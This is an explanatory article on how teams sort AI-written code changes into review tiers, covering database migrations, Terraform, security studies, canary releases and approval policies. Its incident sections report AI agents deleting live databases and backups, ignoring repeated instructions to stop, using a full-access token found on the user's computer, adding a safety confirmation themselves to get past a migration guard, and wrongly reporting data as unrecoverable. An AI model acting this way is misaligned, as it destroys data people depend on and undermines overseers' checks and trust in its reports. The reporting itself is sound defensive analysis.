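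The short lifetime offers much less protection against an attacker who is ready on Monday at 2:00. GitHub warns that an attacker can automate the use of a stolen job token and finish in a fraction of a second, and an attacker could do the same with a publishing credential. A malicious version published at 2:01 also stays on npm after the credential expires, until somebody notices it. To stop that release, the shop would need the human approval in npm's staged publishing.

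## Database migrations and infrastructure definitions

A migration reaches the live database only after the merge, so a reviewer can stop a bad one before it runs there. But a mistake the reviewer misses can delete data the team has no other copy of.

### What a migration does, and under which account

A database stores its records in tables. Each record is a row, and each column holds one kind of information about it. The shop's migration adds a column to the table of customers:

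```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN last_order_date date;
```

Migration tools usually number these scripts and keep a list in the database of the ones that have run. The list can be wrong. Tuist's *Postmortem* (2026) describes two migrations with the same number. The database had already recorded that number, so the tool skipped the second migration. The new server code expected two columns that didn't exist, and every read and write of the table failed for about 21 minutes. A CI job had printed the exact error more than two hours before the deployment, but Tuist's deployments didn't wait for CI to pass.

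During a deployment, the migration normally runs before the new application code starts, because that code needs the new column. The old code therefore runs briefly on the new database structure. It can ignore an extra column, but it fails immediately if the migration has removed or renamed a column it uses.

The application only needs to read and change rows, but a migration has to create, alter and delete tables, so its account needs broader rights. Tuist gives migrations a separate login on its PostgreSQL database. On its other database, ClickHouse, the server's everyday login can also alter tables, so a flaw in the server code could do as much damage there as a bad migration.

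### What an infrastructure definition does

An infrastructure definition is a file that lists the servers, networks and databases a company wants from its cloud provider. Terraform is a widely used tool for these files. It keeps a record, called the state, of everything it manages. The command `terraform plan` compares the file with the state and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state.

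Terraform can create or destroy entire setups, according to Tom's Hardware, so the account that runs it needs permission to delete whatever it manages. If someone removes the few lines that define a database and applies the change, Terraform deletes the database. Some settings can't be changed on an existing resource, so Terraform deletes it and creates a new one, which can leave a database empty.

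### Why undoing the code doesn't undo the effect

If new application code fails, the team can usually redeploy the old version, but that doesn't bring back deleted data. If a migration drops the column that holds customers' phone numbers, another migration can recreate the column, but it will be empty, and the numbers can only be restored from a backup.

Dropping a database column can cause an outage even when the column seems unused. GitHub (2025) reports two outages in August after it dropped columns that were no longer in direct use. A library that translates between GitHub's code and its database still queried them. In the second outage, an average of 36% of Copilot requests failed. GitHub had not finished the repairs from the first outage, so it temporarily blocked all column drops.

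A migration can also stop a service without losing data. A database may lock a table while altering it, blocking other reads and writes. Many changes need the lock only briefly, but some make the database rewrite every row. Requests pile up behind the lock until the database runs out of connections, and then pages that don't use the table fail too. Astalty's *29 June 2026* (2026) describes an update that rebuilt one large table and made the whole application unavailable for about 24 minutes. At Sardine AI, a change to one of the largest tables disrupted service for about 55 minutes.

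Reversing a migration may require the same lock as applying it. Ayush (2026) reports in *Post mortem* that about 10% of requests to the software company Autumn failed for 75 minutes after it changed how two live tables sorted text. The team identified the problem within five minutes and tried to change the tables back, but active queries held locks that blocked the attempt.

### A large column change, in one step and in four

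Suppose the shop's orders table has 80 million rows and stores each total in dollars, such as 19.99. The shop wants to store whole cents instead to avoid rounding errors. The one-step migration converts the column in place and locks the table while it runs. If the database rewrites 50,000 rows per second, nobody can place an order for 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

A mistake in the conversion would be worse. If the migration didn't multiply by 100, the database would round 19.99 to 20, and the cents would be lost from all 80 million orders. Even after a correct conversion, the old application code would show a $19.99 order as $1,999 until the new code started.

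The same migration line can cause a long lock on one database and not on another. youngju.dev (2026) describes a hypothetical 34-minute outage on a table of the same size, caused by adding a required column with a default value on an old database version that has to rewrite every row. Recent versions of PostgreSQL can usually add such a column almost instantly, but a reviewer can't tell from the migration which version will run it.

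After its outage, Autumn adopted a staged approach, which Autumn's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes. The company adds a new column, writes to both columns, copies the old rows in small batches and then switches over. Applied to the shop, with the removal of the old column as a last stage, it would look like this:

| Stage | What happens | What the shop can reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add | A migration adds an empty column for cents | Everything. The shop drops the new column, which holds no data |
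| Copy | The application writes new orders to both columns while a script fills in the old rows | Everything. The shop stops the script, clears the new column and starts again |
| Switch | The application reads the new column but still writes to both | Everything. The shop redeploys the previous version, and the old column is up to date |
| Remove | The application stops using the old column, and then a migration drops it | Little. If the conversion was wrong, only a backup has the original totals |

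If the script copies 10,000 rows at a time, it needs 8,000 batches. At 0.2 seconds per batch with a 0.3-second pause between batches, the copying takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. That is more than twice as long as the one-step version, but customers can keep ordering. The shop also needs several deployments instead of one. An agent can write the scripts quickly, but it can't shorten the time needed to check whether the new totals are right.

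The removal should wait for that check. *Postmortem* (Cable, 2026) describes how the game-services company LootLocker moved to a new database in April 2026 and deleted the old one about six minutes later. Within an hour, the team noticed a problem. Some records had never reached the new database, and recovering them took about two days, partly because the former provider first had to restore the old one. LootLocker doesn't mention an AI agent in its account.

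### An AI-written migration that passed review

Buildkite, a CI company, merged an AI-written migration that renamed a column in its users table. The migration ran on May 1, 2026, before the new application code was in place, and the old code immediately failed whenever it tried to load a user. Buildkite (2026) reports 19 minutes of severe disruption for most customers. Engineers spent the first 12 minutes preparing to roll back the code before they realized a rollback wouldn't help. They then recreated the old column by hand.

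Buildkite's safeguards failed together. Its migration library blocks dangerous changes unless an engineer adds a note confirming that the change is safe, but the AI tool had added the note itself. An automated reviewer posted a warning, but it posted the same general one on every migration, and people had stopped noticing it. The migration was easier to overlook because it was in the same pull request as the code that needed it, and the tests ran only the new code on the new database structure.

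Buildkite has told its agents not to add the confirmation and is making the warning about renames more specific. The company also plans to block migrations that would break the code already running, probably by testing that code on the new schema. The test is the most promising of these changes, since it doesn't depend on an agent following instructions or a tired reviewer reading a comment.

### Agents that ran the command themselves

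A review tier applies to failures like Buildkite's outage. In the best-known data-loss cases, however, the agents ran destructive commands directly, so there was no pull request to review.

In July 2025, an agent from the app-building company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles. The agent had kept changing code despite repeated instructions to stop. It could reach the live data because, unknown to SaaStr, the app used the same database for development and for customers. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but according to Fortune (2025), SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it.

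In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind a platform for online courses. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* explains that he had added a new website to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. He was working on a new computer that didn't have the state file, so Terraform started creating everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete the duplicates.

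He then gave Claude the old state file, intending it to compare the two sets of resources. Claude replaced the current file with the old one and ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the real database, the network around it and the automatic backups. Claude had announced the command, and Grigorev hadn't stopped it because it sounded reasonable. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

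Two months later, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent also deleted the backups stored with the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

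In the hosting company Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway token on the user's computer. The token gave access to the user's entire account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion made by a program took effect immediately. Railway later recovered all of the data.

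In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal project within about ten minutes. The agent was using Prisma, a migration tool that works out changes in a temporary "shadow" database, and gave it the live database's address as the shadow database's address. According to Prisma, the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without confirmation. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that the wipe affected all 22 tables and that the developer could restore most of the content. People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes running the same kind of command by hand, with the same result.

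Companies don't always agree that the agent was to blame. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in December 2025, interrupting a system for 13 hours. Amazon says the cause was a misconfigured role, not AI, and that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region. Both explanations could be true, because the role could have allowed a deletion that the agent then chose to make. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, even when there is no pull request.

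In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases where agents caused damage with no attacker involved. These cases don't show how often agents destroy data, because the count doesn't include sessions that ended without damage.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to measure how often AI-written migrations lock live tables, break running code or lose data. Studies of AI "migration" often use the word in another sense. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), for example, tests an agent that translates database programs from Oracle to PostgreSQL. It installs each translated program in a test database and compares its behavior with Oracle's. That comparison is useful to a company changing database suppliers, but it doesn't measure what happens when an 80-million-row table changes while customers are using it.

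There is more evidence on infrastructure definitions, mostly about security. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) gave 100 tasks to 12 model configurations and ran three security scanners on the 1,196 files they produced and on 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the AI-written ones had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many security findings per resource (such as a server or storage bucket). The gap was widest for files with one resource (4.9 times) and was not statistically significant for those with 20 or more.

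The comparison is less fair than it looks, because 52 of the 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, and the people who wrote the other files weren't given those tasks. Every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate when those tasks were excluded. Only 15 tasks didn't mention security at all, and for these the ratio was 4.0 or 2.5, depending on who classified the tasks. The study is decent evidence that AI-written definitions need scanning, but it only weakly shows what models do when nobody mentions security.

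*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 tasks. The models wrote valid Terraform 79% to 85% of the time. When the prompt didn't mention security, none of the valid files in the main comparison passed every check by the scanner Checkov. When the prompt listed the required checks, 23% of Claude Opus 4's files passed Checkov and 92.5% passed Trivy, a less strict scanner. The other two models did worse on both scanners.

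Requiring a pass on every check is a harsh standard, and results depend heavily on how researchers count. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) reports security compliance of over 70% on its 153 tasks, but Vargas and colleagues cite 8.4% for the same benchmark. The two figures may be based on different versions or definitions.

In these infrastructure studies, models had to write new definitions. None of the studies tested whether an agent editing an existing setup would delete a database that was in use, as happened to Grigorev.

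### Keeping the agent's account away from live data

An agent can't delete a database that its account has no permission to change. After the SaaStr incident, Replit separated development databases from live ones. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now cannot modify the live database, although for most apps it can read a copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app and approves them. The agent therefore proposes these changes to the live database instead of making them directly, so a review tier can cover them.

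Separate accounts work only if the agent can't get the powerful credential. PocketOS's agent found a token that nobody had given it for the task. A token limited to a test project would have protected the live database even if the agent had found it. Separate accounts don't stop a bad migration that somebody approves, because the deployment runs it under the powerful account.

### Previews and rehearsals

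A preview lets a person see what a change will do before it is applied. Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. A plan is only as accurate as the state file, but even an inaccurate plan can reveal a problem. His first warning was a long list of new resources for a setup that already existed.

Previews of database changes can be ambiguous. If someone renames a column, a tool that compares the old and new structures may show a deletion and an addition. Replit asks the user to confirm a rename and warns that it will otherwise drop the data. A misconfigured preview can also be dangerous. The Prisma command that emptied the live database was meant only to compare two structures.

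Warnings work better if they stop the process. Astalty's automated check had flagged its slow migration, but the warning was only advisory and the reviewers didn't see a risk. The company now blocks such changes until two engineering leads approve them. Prisma (2026) announced that it had extended its safety checkpoint for AI agents to a command that allows data loss, less than two weeks before the July incident. That incident involved a different command.

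Rehearsing a migration on a copy of the database can reveal a failed conversion or missing data, but it may not reveal a locking problem, because nobody else is using the copy. spashii.vercel.app's *the deploy that wasn't zero-downtime* (2025) describes a migration that worked on a copy of the live structure, then took the application down because the live database had active users. Testing on a smaller database can also miss problems. MIT Open Learning (2026) describes a change to a database query that passed review by the two most senior engineers and showed no problems in testing, then caused a three-hour outage on the much larger live database. A rehearsal with a full-size copy and simulated traffic would be more realistic, but it costs more, and the copy needs protection if it contains customers' data.

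Rehearsals miss some problems, so it helps to be able to stop a migration partway. GitHub (2026) is adding automatic controls that pause a running migration when the database becomes too slow or too many of its connections are in use. These controls suit a migration that copies data in small batches. A one-step rewrite is harder to pause because it holds its lock until it finishes or the team cancels it.

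### Deletion protection and backups

Deletion protection stops a cloud provider from deleting a resource until someone turns the protection off. Grigorev enabled it in both Terraform and AWS. He notes that someone can still disable it with a command, so it works better against accidents than against an agent that responds to a blocked deletion by disabling the protection. Removing the agent's permission to change the setting would prevent this.

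A delay before permanent deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has kept deleted storage volumes for 48 hours, even when a program deletes them (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Before this change, a Railway employee told another customer that a volume deleted on April 13 was gone for good (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The delay applies only to whole volumes, so it doesn't protect a table that a migration drops from a database.

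Backups cover that case, provided the agent's credentials can't delete them too. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared with his database, and PocketOS could no longer see its own. Both hosting companies had another copy, but neither customer had known they could count on it. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Storing them under a separate cloud account, with credentials that no agent has, would be safer.

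Grigorev also restores a backup every night and runs a simple query on it, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work. Even a working backup only contains data from before it was made. If the shop backs up at 2 a.m. and an agent wipes the database at 5 p.m., the shop loses 15 hours of orders, unless it keeps a continuous log of changes somewhere the agent can't reach.

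## Production code

The shop's migration finishes within minutes or hours, but the order-date lookup runs continuously for as long as the shop keeps it, and anyone with a browser can send it input.

### What production code runs as

The lookup is part of the shop's server program, which runs under a service account, a login for a program rather than a person. This account can read and change customers' records, and the program also holds the live key to the payment company. All the code in the program normally shares this access, so even a function that formats dates could copy every customer's address if it were malicious.

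Much of the input to production code also comes from outsiders, whereas a test's author usually chooses its input. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit an ordinary mistake without getting hostile code merged. For example, if the lookup trusts a customer number sent by the browser, one customer could see another's orders.

### A date label and a login check

Suppose an AI agent writes two short pieces of code for an online shop, one that displays the date and one that checks passwords. A mistake in the date code would show customers the wrong date, while a mistake in the password check could let a stranger into any account. Code that charges cards is similar in risk to the password check, because a fault could bill thousands of people twice and the shop would have to refund them.

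The security company SRLabs warns that code that only looks correct is dangerous in areas such as moving money and handling approvals. Larridin, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, recommends extra scrutiny for code that handles logins, permissions or personal data. Both companies have a commercial interest, but their advice follows from what the code can do.

Display code is too broad a category to call safe. If a shop's page shows a gift message that somebody else wrote, and the code inserts it without cleaning it, the reader's browser may run the message as a program. That program can then act with the reader's login. This flaw is called cross-site scripting. Displaying a date from the shop's own database carries almost none of this risk.

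The shop could limit what its ordinary code can access by moving payments into a separate service with its own account. The date helper would then be unable to read the payment key. However, the shop would have another service to maintain, and the main program would still need some way to request a charge.

### How models do on security tests

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, regularly tests how securely models write code. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do. The function can be written safely or unsafely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode checks the answer with its own scanner.

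| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Answers without the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure cryptography | The code protects data with a method that attackers can break | 86% |
| SQL injection | The database treats a stranger's text as part of a command | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | A browser runs a stranger's text as a program | 15% |
| Log injection | A stranger's text can forge entries in the service's log | 13% |

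Veracode's explanation, which fits the results, is that models recognize unsafe patterns within a line or two but struggle to track untrusted input through a program. But a real application may sanitize that input in another file, which a test of one function wouldn't show.

The overall pass rate was 55%. The four rates in the table average 49%, even though each flaw has the same number of tasks, so the overall figure probably covers a different set of models. In July, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gave an average of 56%, and the rate for each flaw had changed by no more than a point. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%. Six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%, a difference of two or three tasks.

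Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain in October, when the average reached 62% and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that nearly all of the gain came from one kind of flaw. That flaw is log injection, since scores for cryptography and SQL injection barely changed and the score for cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%. Log injection is usually the least harmful of the four, so the higher average probably overstates the improvement in safety.

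Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task targeted. Checkmarx, another seller of security tools, paid for the study but says it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions.

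Veracode's figures include no human score on the same tasks, so they don't show whether a typical developer would do better or worse than 62%. Veracode also reports in *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) that it tested raw models, without agent tools, other safeguards or human review.

### AI-written code against people's code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, included a human baseline. They collected 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects. They then gave each function's description to three families of AI models and scanned both the human and AI versions with Semgrep. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding.

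| Language | People | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

People did better than the models in Python and Java. In C, their code had more high-severity findings than any model's (13,565, against 5,941 to 11,491). This was mostly because people made more buffer overflow errors, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

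The AI functions were only about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think this is partly because the models left out things like error handling. In Python and Java, the difference per line is therefore even larger than the table suggests. However, the human functions came from finished projects, where somebody may already have fixed the worst problems, while the models had only a description to work from.

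These models are also old. Improta and colleagues gave 600 of the harder tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and Semgrep flagged 30.2% of its answers, compared with 22.7% of the human versions. The gap was clearest in Python (28.0% versus 15.5%). High-severity findings were about equally common in Java and C. The researchers had chosen tasks on which at least two of the older models produced similar problems, which may have favored the human code.

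Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, examined code that developers had already added to their projects. To find AI code, they searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched each piece with up to two human-written pieces from the same project, in the same language and usually of similar length. The human-written code predated the project's first marked use of AI.

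GitHub's CodeQL scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. About half of these alerts concerned unused or ineffective code, which is seldom dangerous. The rates of high-risk alerts, which are more relevant to security, were almost identical, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. The AI sample includes only code from developers who said they used AI, and they may be more careful than average.

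Agents' pull requests also compare well with people's. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched 8,933 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. A pattern search can't confirm that a flaw is exploitable or detect a missing login check.

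### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. All of Veracode's tasks offer a chance to make a particular security mistake, while most real changes don't. If one change in ten offered such a chance and a model made the mistake in 40% of those cases, only 4% of its changes would be flawed. So Veracode's 38% failure rate in October doesn't mean that 38% of a team's AI-written changes are vulnerable.

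Mao and colleagues suggest that developers also revise the model's code to fit the project before a team accepts it. People may also give agents the easier jobs, and reviewers reject some bad work, but flaws still get through. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, 2026) examined 675 security-related agent pull requests and found that projects merged many of the flawed ones. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found potentially insecure patterns in 5,142 AI-written commits across 1,643 repositories.

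Working inside a real project can also make an agent's code worse. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that an agent may treat a flaw in the existing code as an example to follow and introduce more vulnerabilities like it. A test that supplies only a short function would not detect this.

Studies also disagree about the languages in which AI code is worse than human code. Improta and colleagues found that AI code was worse in Python and Java but had fewer severe findings in C. Mao and colleagues found more high-risk alerts in AI code in C and fewer in Python and Java. The two studies used different scanners, models and ways of choosing code, so neither is a good reason for a team to relax its review of one language.

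On this evidence, there is more reason to review code closely because it handles passwords, payments or text from strangers than because an AI wrote it. Volume still matters, because more code with the same rate of serious flaws means more serious flaws.

### Releasing to a few customers first

Even good review misses mistakes, and not all code gets a full review. Larridin cites a New Relic survey in which 62% of US technology decision-makers said their teams often or always ship AI-written code without checking it line by line. A team can limit the damage from missed mistakes by controlling how many customers get the new code at once.

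Google has used canary releases for years. In a canary release, a small part of the service runs the new version while the rest keeps the old one for comparison. If the new version does noticeably worse, monitoring software can return all users to the old one, which is called automatic rollback. Roth (2015), a Google engineer, wrote that most outages of Google's services resulted from deploying a change. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in an O'Reilly book, explains that even a fully automated release process can't catch every defect before real traffic arrives.

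A feature flag gives finer control through a setting that the program checks while running to decide whether to use a piece of new code. The shop could install the new version everywhere but turn on the order date for only 1% of customers, then turn it off without another deployment.

Suppose the shop's service handles 10,000 requests a minute, and the new version fails on 5% of the requests it receives. The old version almost never fails. Monitoring checks every five minutes and raises an alarm once the new version has produced at least 50 errors, because a few errors could occur by chance. Rollback takes another two minutes.

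| | Released to 1% | Released to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests reaching the new version per minute | 100 | 10,000 |
| Errors per minute | 5 | 500 |
| Time until the alarm | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Requests handled before the alarm | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Requests handled by the end of the rollback | 1,200 | 70,000 |
| Failed requests in total | 60 | 3,500 |

The small release avoids about 98% of the failures, although the alarm takes twice as long to go off. This works only if the shop has enough traffic. If it got only 100 requests a minute, a 1% release would send one a minute to the new version, and the 50th error would take about 17 hours to appear.

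In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen write that their company, CloudKitchens, uses canary releases for over 80% of its service releases. They hadn't yet seen code quality fall as AI wrote more of the code, and they credit careful human inspection for this, but they wanted a lighter safeguard in case quality did fall.

### What monitoring misses

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes the 1% stage as a narrow check for crashes, spikes in errors and slowdowns. Spotify says that catching problems at this stage regularly prevents much more damaging incidents. The stage can easily miss rarer faults. If the shop's new code failed on one request in 10,000, an hour at 1% would probably produce no failures. At full release, the same fault would cause 1,440 failures a day.

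A data leak may go unnoticed. If the lookup returns another customer's order date, the page still loads quickly and the server records a success. The shop might find out only when a customer complains, and rolling back the code can't undo the disclosure. Monitoring could catch the leak by comparing the customer on each order with the customer who is logged in, but somebody has to anticipate that mistake and write the check.

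A security flaw can also sit in the code for months because ordinary customers never trigger it, and the first person to use it may be an attacker. Unless an attacker happens to try it during the rollout, a gradual release won't reveal the flaw, and the new version will pass at both 1% and 100%. Scanning and careful reading are more useful against such flaws, which is a reason to keep them for login code even when every release starts small.

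Even when monitoring catches a fault, rolling back may not be enough. Restoring the old version doesn't refund a double charge, and the old version may not run at all if a migration has removed a column it needs.

### Code behind a switched-off flag

Teams often rate code behind a switched-off feature flag as low risk, because a mistake in it shouldn't affect anyone if no customer can run it. Developers can also use the flag to merge a large feature in small pieces before it is finished. An agent's half-built refund page might therefore reasonably get a light review.

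But a flag controls only the code that checks it. As with test files, loading a new file or package can run some of its code immediately, which can crash the server at startup even when the feature is off. The agent may also have edited a function that existing pages use, and that edit takes effect whether or not the flag is on.

Some feature flags only hide a button, such as one for issuing refunds. If the server still accepts refund requests, someone could send one without using the page. The reviewer needs to check that the server refuses these requests while the flag is off.

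Turning the flag on later can create a larger gap in review. A reviewer may have approved the refund code quickly because nobody could use it. Three months later, a product manager switches it on from a settings page, without a pull request or a second review. The unchanged code can now send out money. To prevent this, the shop can review the code at the start as if the flag were on, or require the same approval for switching it on as for merging live refund code. Reviewing it at the start takes time, and some of the features may never launch. If the shop waits until the switch, someone has to read all the pieces together, including any that other developers have since changed.

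## How published policies sort changes into tiers

The shop has to recognize refund code among hundreds of other changes before it can review that code as if it were live. Published policies sort changes by which files they touch, what they are about, how large they are and who wrote them. Most policies combine at least two of these criteria.

Some guidance leaves the sorting to each team. In a guide to reviewing AI-generated code, GitHub tells developers to ask teammates to look at complex or sensitive changes, but it doesn't define "sensitive". It also tells developers to watch for tests that an agent has deleted or skipped.

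### Sorting by file path

On GitHub, teams write path rules in a CODEOWNERS file, which lists files and folders with the people responsible for them. Path rules are predictable because anyone can look up who must approve an edit to a payments folder, for example, and nothing the author writes in the pull request changes who that is.

cubic, which sells an AI code reviewer, lets customers allow it to approve pull requests. It suggests that they list files it may never approve, such as migrations, infrastructure, logins and billing. If one file in a pull request is on that list, cubic won't approve any of it.

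A team can also do the reverse and list the only folders where cubic may approve changes. Every changed file must be in a listed folder, and a renamed file must meet this rule under both its old and new paths. Otherwise someone could get a protected file approved by moving it into the documentation folder. This approach is safer because changes in a folder nobody thought about go to a person, but it saves less time.

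A file's path is a weak guide to what the file contains or what uses it. The malicious data in the xz backdoor was in a test folder, and a function that rounds a shop's prices might be in a folder of general helpers.

### Sorting by subject

An AI classifier can sort a change by its content, regardless of where the files are. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses one on the repository for its website, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. The classifier, Google's Gemini model, reads each pull request's title, description and changed lines, then assigns one of two labels.

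| Label | Subjects | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIGH | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure | A person must approve |
| LOW | Page layout and styling, tests, documentation, refactors (rewrites meant to keep the same behavior), switched-off feature flags | Vercel's agent approves, though the author can still ask for a review |

The model must quote lines from the change before labeling it, so that it bases the label on the code rather than the title. Vercel tuned it to err toward HIGH because a false HIGH adds one unnecessary review, while a false LOW lets risky code through unread. The model labels 93% of data integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, so it misses about one in 13. It wrongly labels only 0.2% of styling changes HIGH.

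The model is designed to rate a change LOW if it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines, which works against that caution because the danger may be somewhere else. For example, a new version number for a package looks harmless no matter what the package now contains.

Other companies also use classifiers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes one at Anthropic that decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people, though some paths always need a person's approval. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that scores each change with a risk model and then runs fixed checks, such as tests, before accepting it.

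A classifier reads text that the author wrote, so an author may be able to influence the label. Vercel removes invisible characters from the text, gives the model no tools and accepts only the two labels as answers. If the model fails or returns anything else, a person reviews the change. An attacker would aim to get a dangerous change labeled LOW, so Vercel seems too optimistic in saying that the worst result of a successful attack would be one low-risk pull request approved automatically. Vercel's path rules would still apply, but only to the files they cover.

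Mawer (2026) argues in *Claude Approvals* that classifiers should only add reviewers, never remove them, so that a wrong or manipulated answer can't reduce the review a change would otherwise get. This rule would eliminate most of what Vercel gains from its classifier, which it built to decide which changes can skip human review. Mawer would still let AI approve changes on narrow, low-risk paths.

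### Sorting by size

People find large changes harder to review and undo. Vercel labels any pull request with 100 or more changed files HIGH without running the model. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a stricter approach, in which the customer-service software company's approval agent refuses any change that is too big, complex or broad and asks the engineer to split it up. Intercom wants the smaller changes that result, because they are easier to test and roll back.

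Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses the size of a change to decide how many AI agents review it. According to sysdesign-wiki's notes on the system, a change of up to 10 lines is "trivial" and one of up to 100 lines is "lite", if it touches no more than 20 files. Anything larger gets a full review, as does any change to a security-sensitive file.

Cloudflare doesn't count lockfiles or most machine-generated files toward the total, but always counts migrations. Leaving out lockfiles makes sense because they are long, but a pull request that brings in dozens of indirect packages may then count as a one-line change.

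The size of a change is a poor indicator of what it can reach, as the one-word edit from `read` to `write` in the shop's workflow shows. A size limit therefore needs a path or subject rule alongside it, and Vercel and Cloudflare both have such a rule.

GitHub, by contrast, has let Copilot review very large pull requests since August 2026, which it didn't cover before. GitHub (2026) announced this together with reviews of pull requests opened by bots. Reviewing a change is less risky than approving it, and a partial review of a huge change is probably better than none.

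### Sorting by author

Vercel's classifier labels pull requests from first-time contributors and placeholder accounts, but its agent never approves them. By default, cubic doesn't approve outsiders' pull requests to public repositories either. Teams can also restrict cubic's approvals to certain authors, such as the update tools Dependabot and Renovate.

These rules are aimed at strangers, so they do little about mistakes by trusted colleagues or attacks through a colleague's account. Shai-Hulud, for example, spread by taking over the accounts of genuine maintainers.

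They are also a poor way to identify AI-written code, because an agent can push with a developer's login. A rule requiring an extra reviewer for AI-written changes would depend on developers saying when they used an agent.

Some policies let the author of a change dispute review findings. With cubic, the author of a pull request or a coding agent working on it can reply that a finding is wrong, and the finding then stops blocking approval. Under cubic's default policy, another agent checks the reply against the code and can still request human review. Under its most permissive policy, cubic approves the change once no findings remain open. It recommends this setting only for repositories where approval on that basis is acceptable.

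### Who has to approve

Once a change has a tier, the policy has to specify whose approval is enough. Anthropic requires strict human approval for some entire codebases. Where AI reviewers can approve changes, people check a sample weighted toward the riskier ones. Clinton adds that new AI reviewers start in shadow mode, where they only comment and a person still approves. His team also tries to get malicious changes past them, which tests them against attacks as well as ordinary mistakes.

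The Claude Code team wants most of its changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Its AI reviewers look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on their findings, and unresolved findings block the merge. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer is Claude. In paddo's own logs, another company's model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. These logs come from one developer, and a second pass by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. But reviewers built on the same model may well share blind spots, even if each has a different task.

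Anthropic began selling a similar system on November 23, 2026. *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three agents: one reviews pull requests, another fixes problems, and a third, Claude Approvals, decides who still has to approve. The team writes its rules in a file in the repository. The rules can depend on paths, size, author or a classifier's output, and when several match, the strictest applies.

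*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic in which an agent corrected a confusing page of documentation. The AI reviewer found nothing that should block the change, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the fix was merged that evening. Few people would object to light review for a documentation fix like this.

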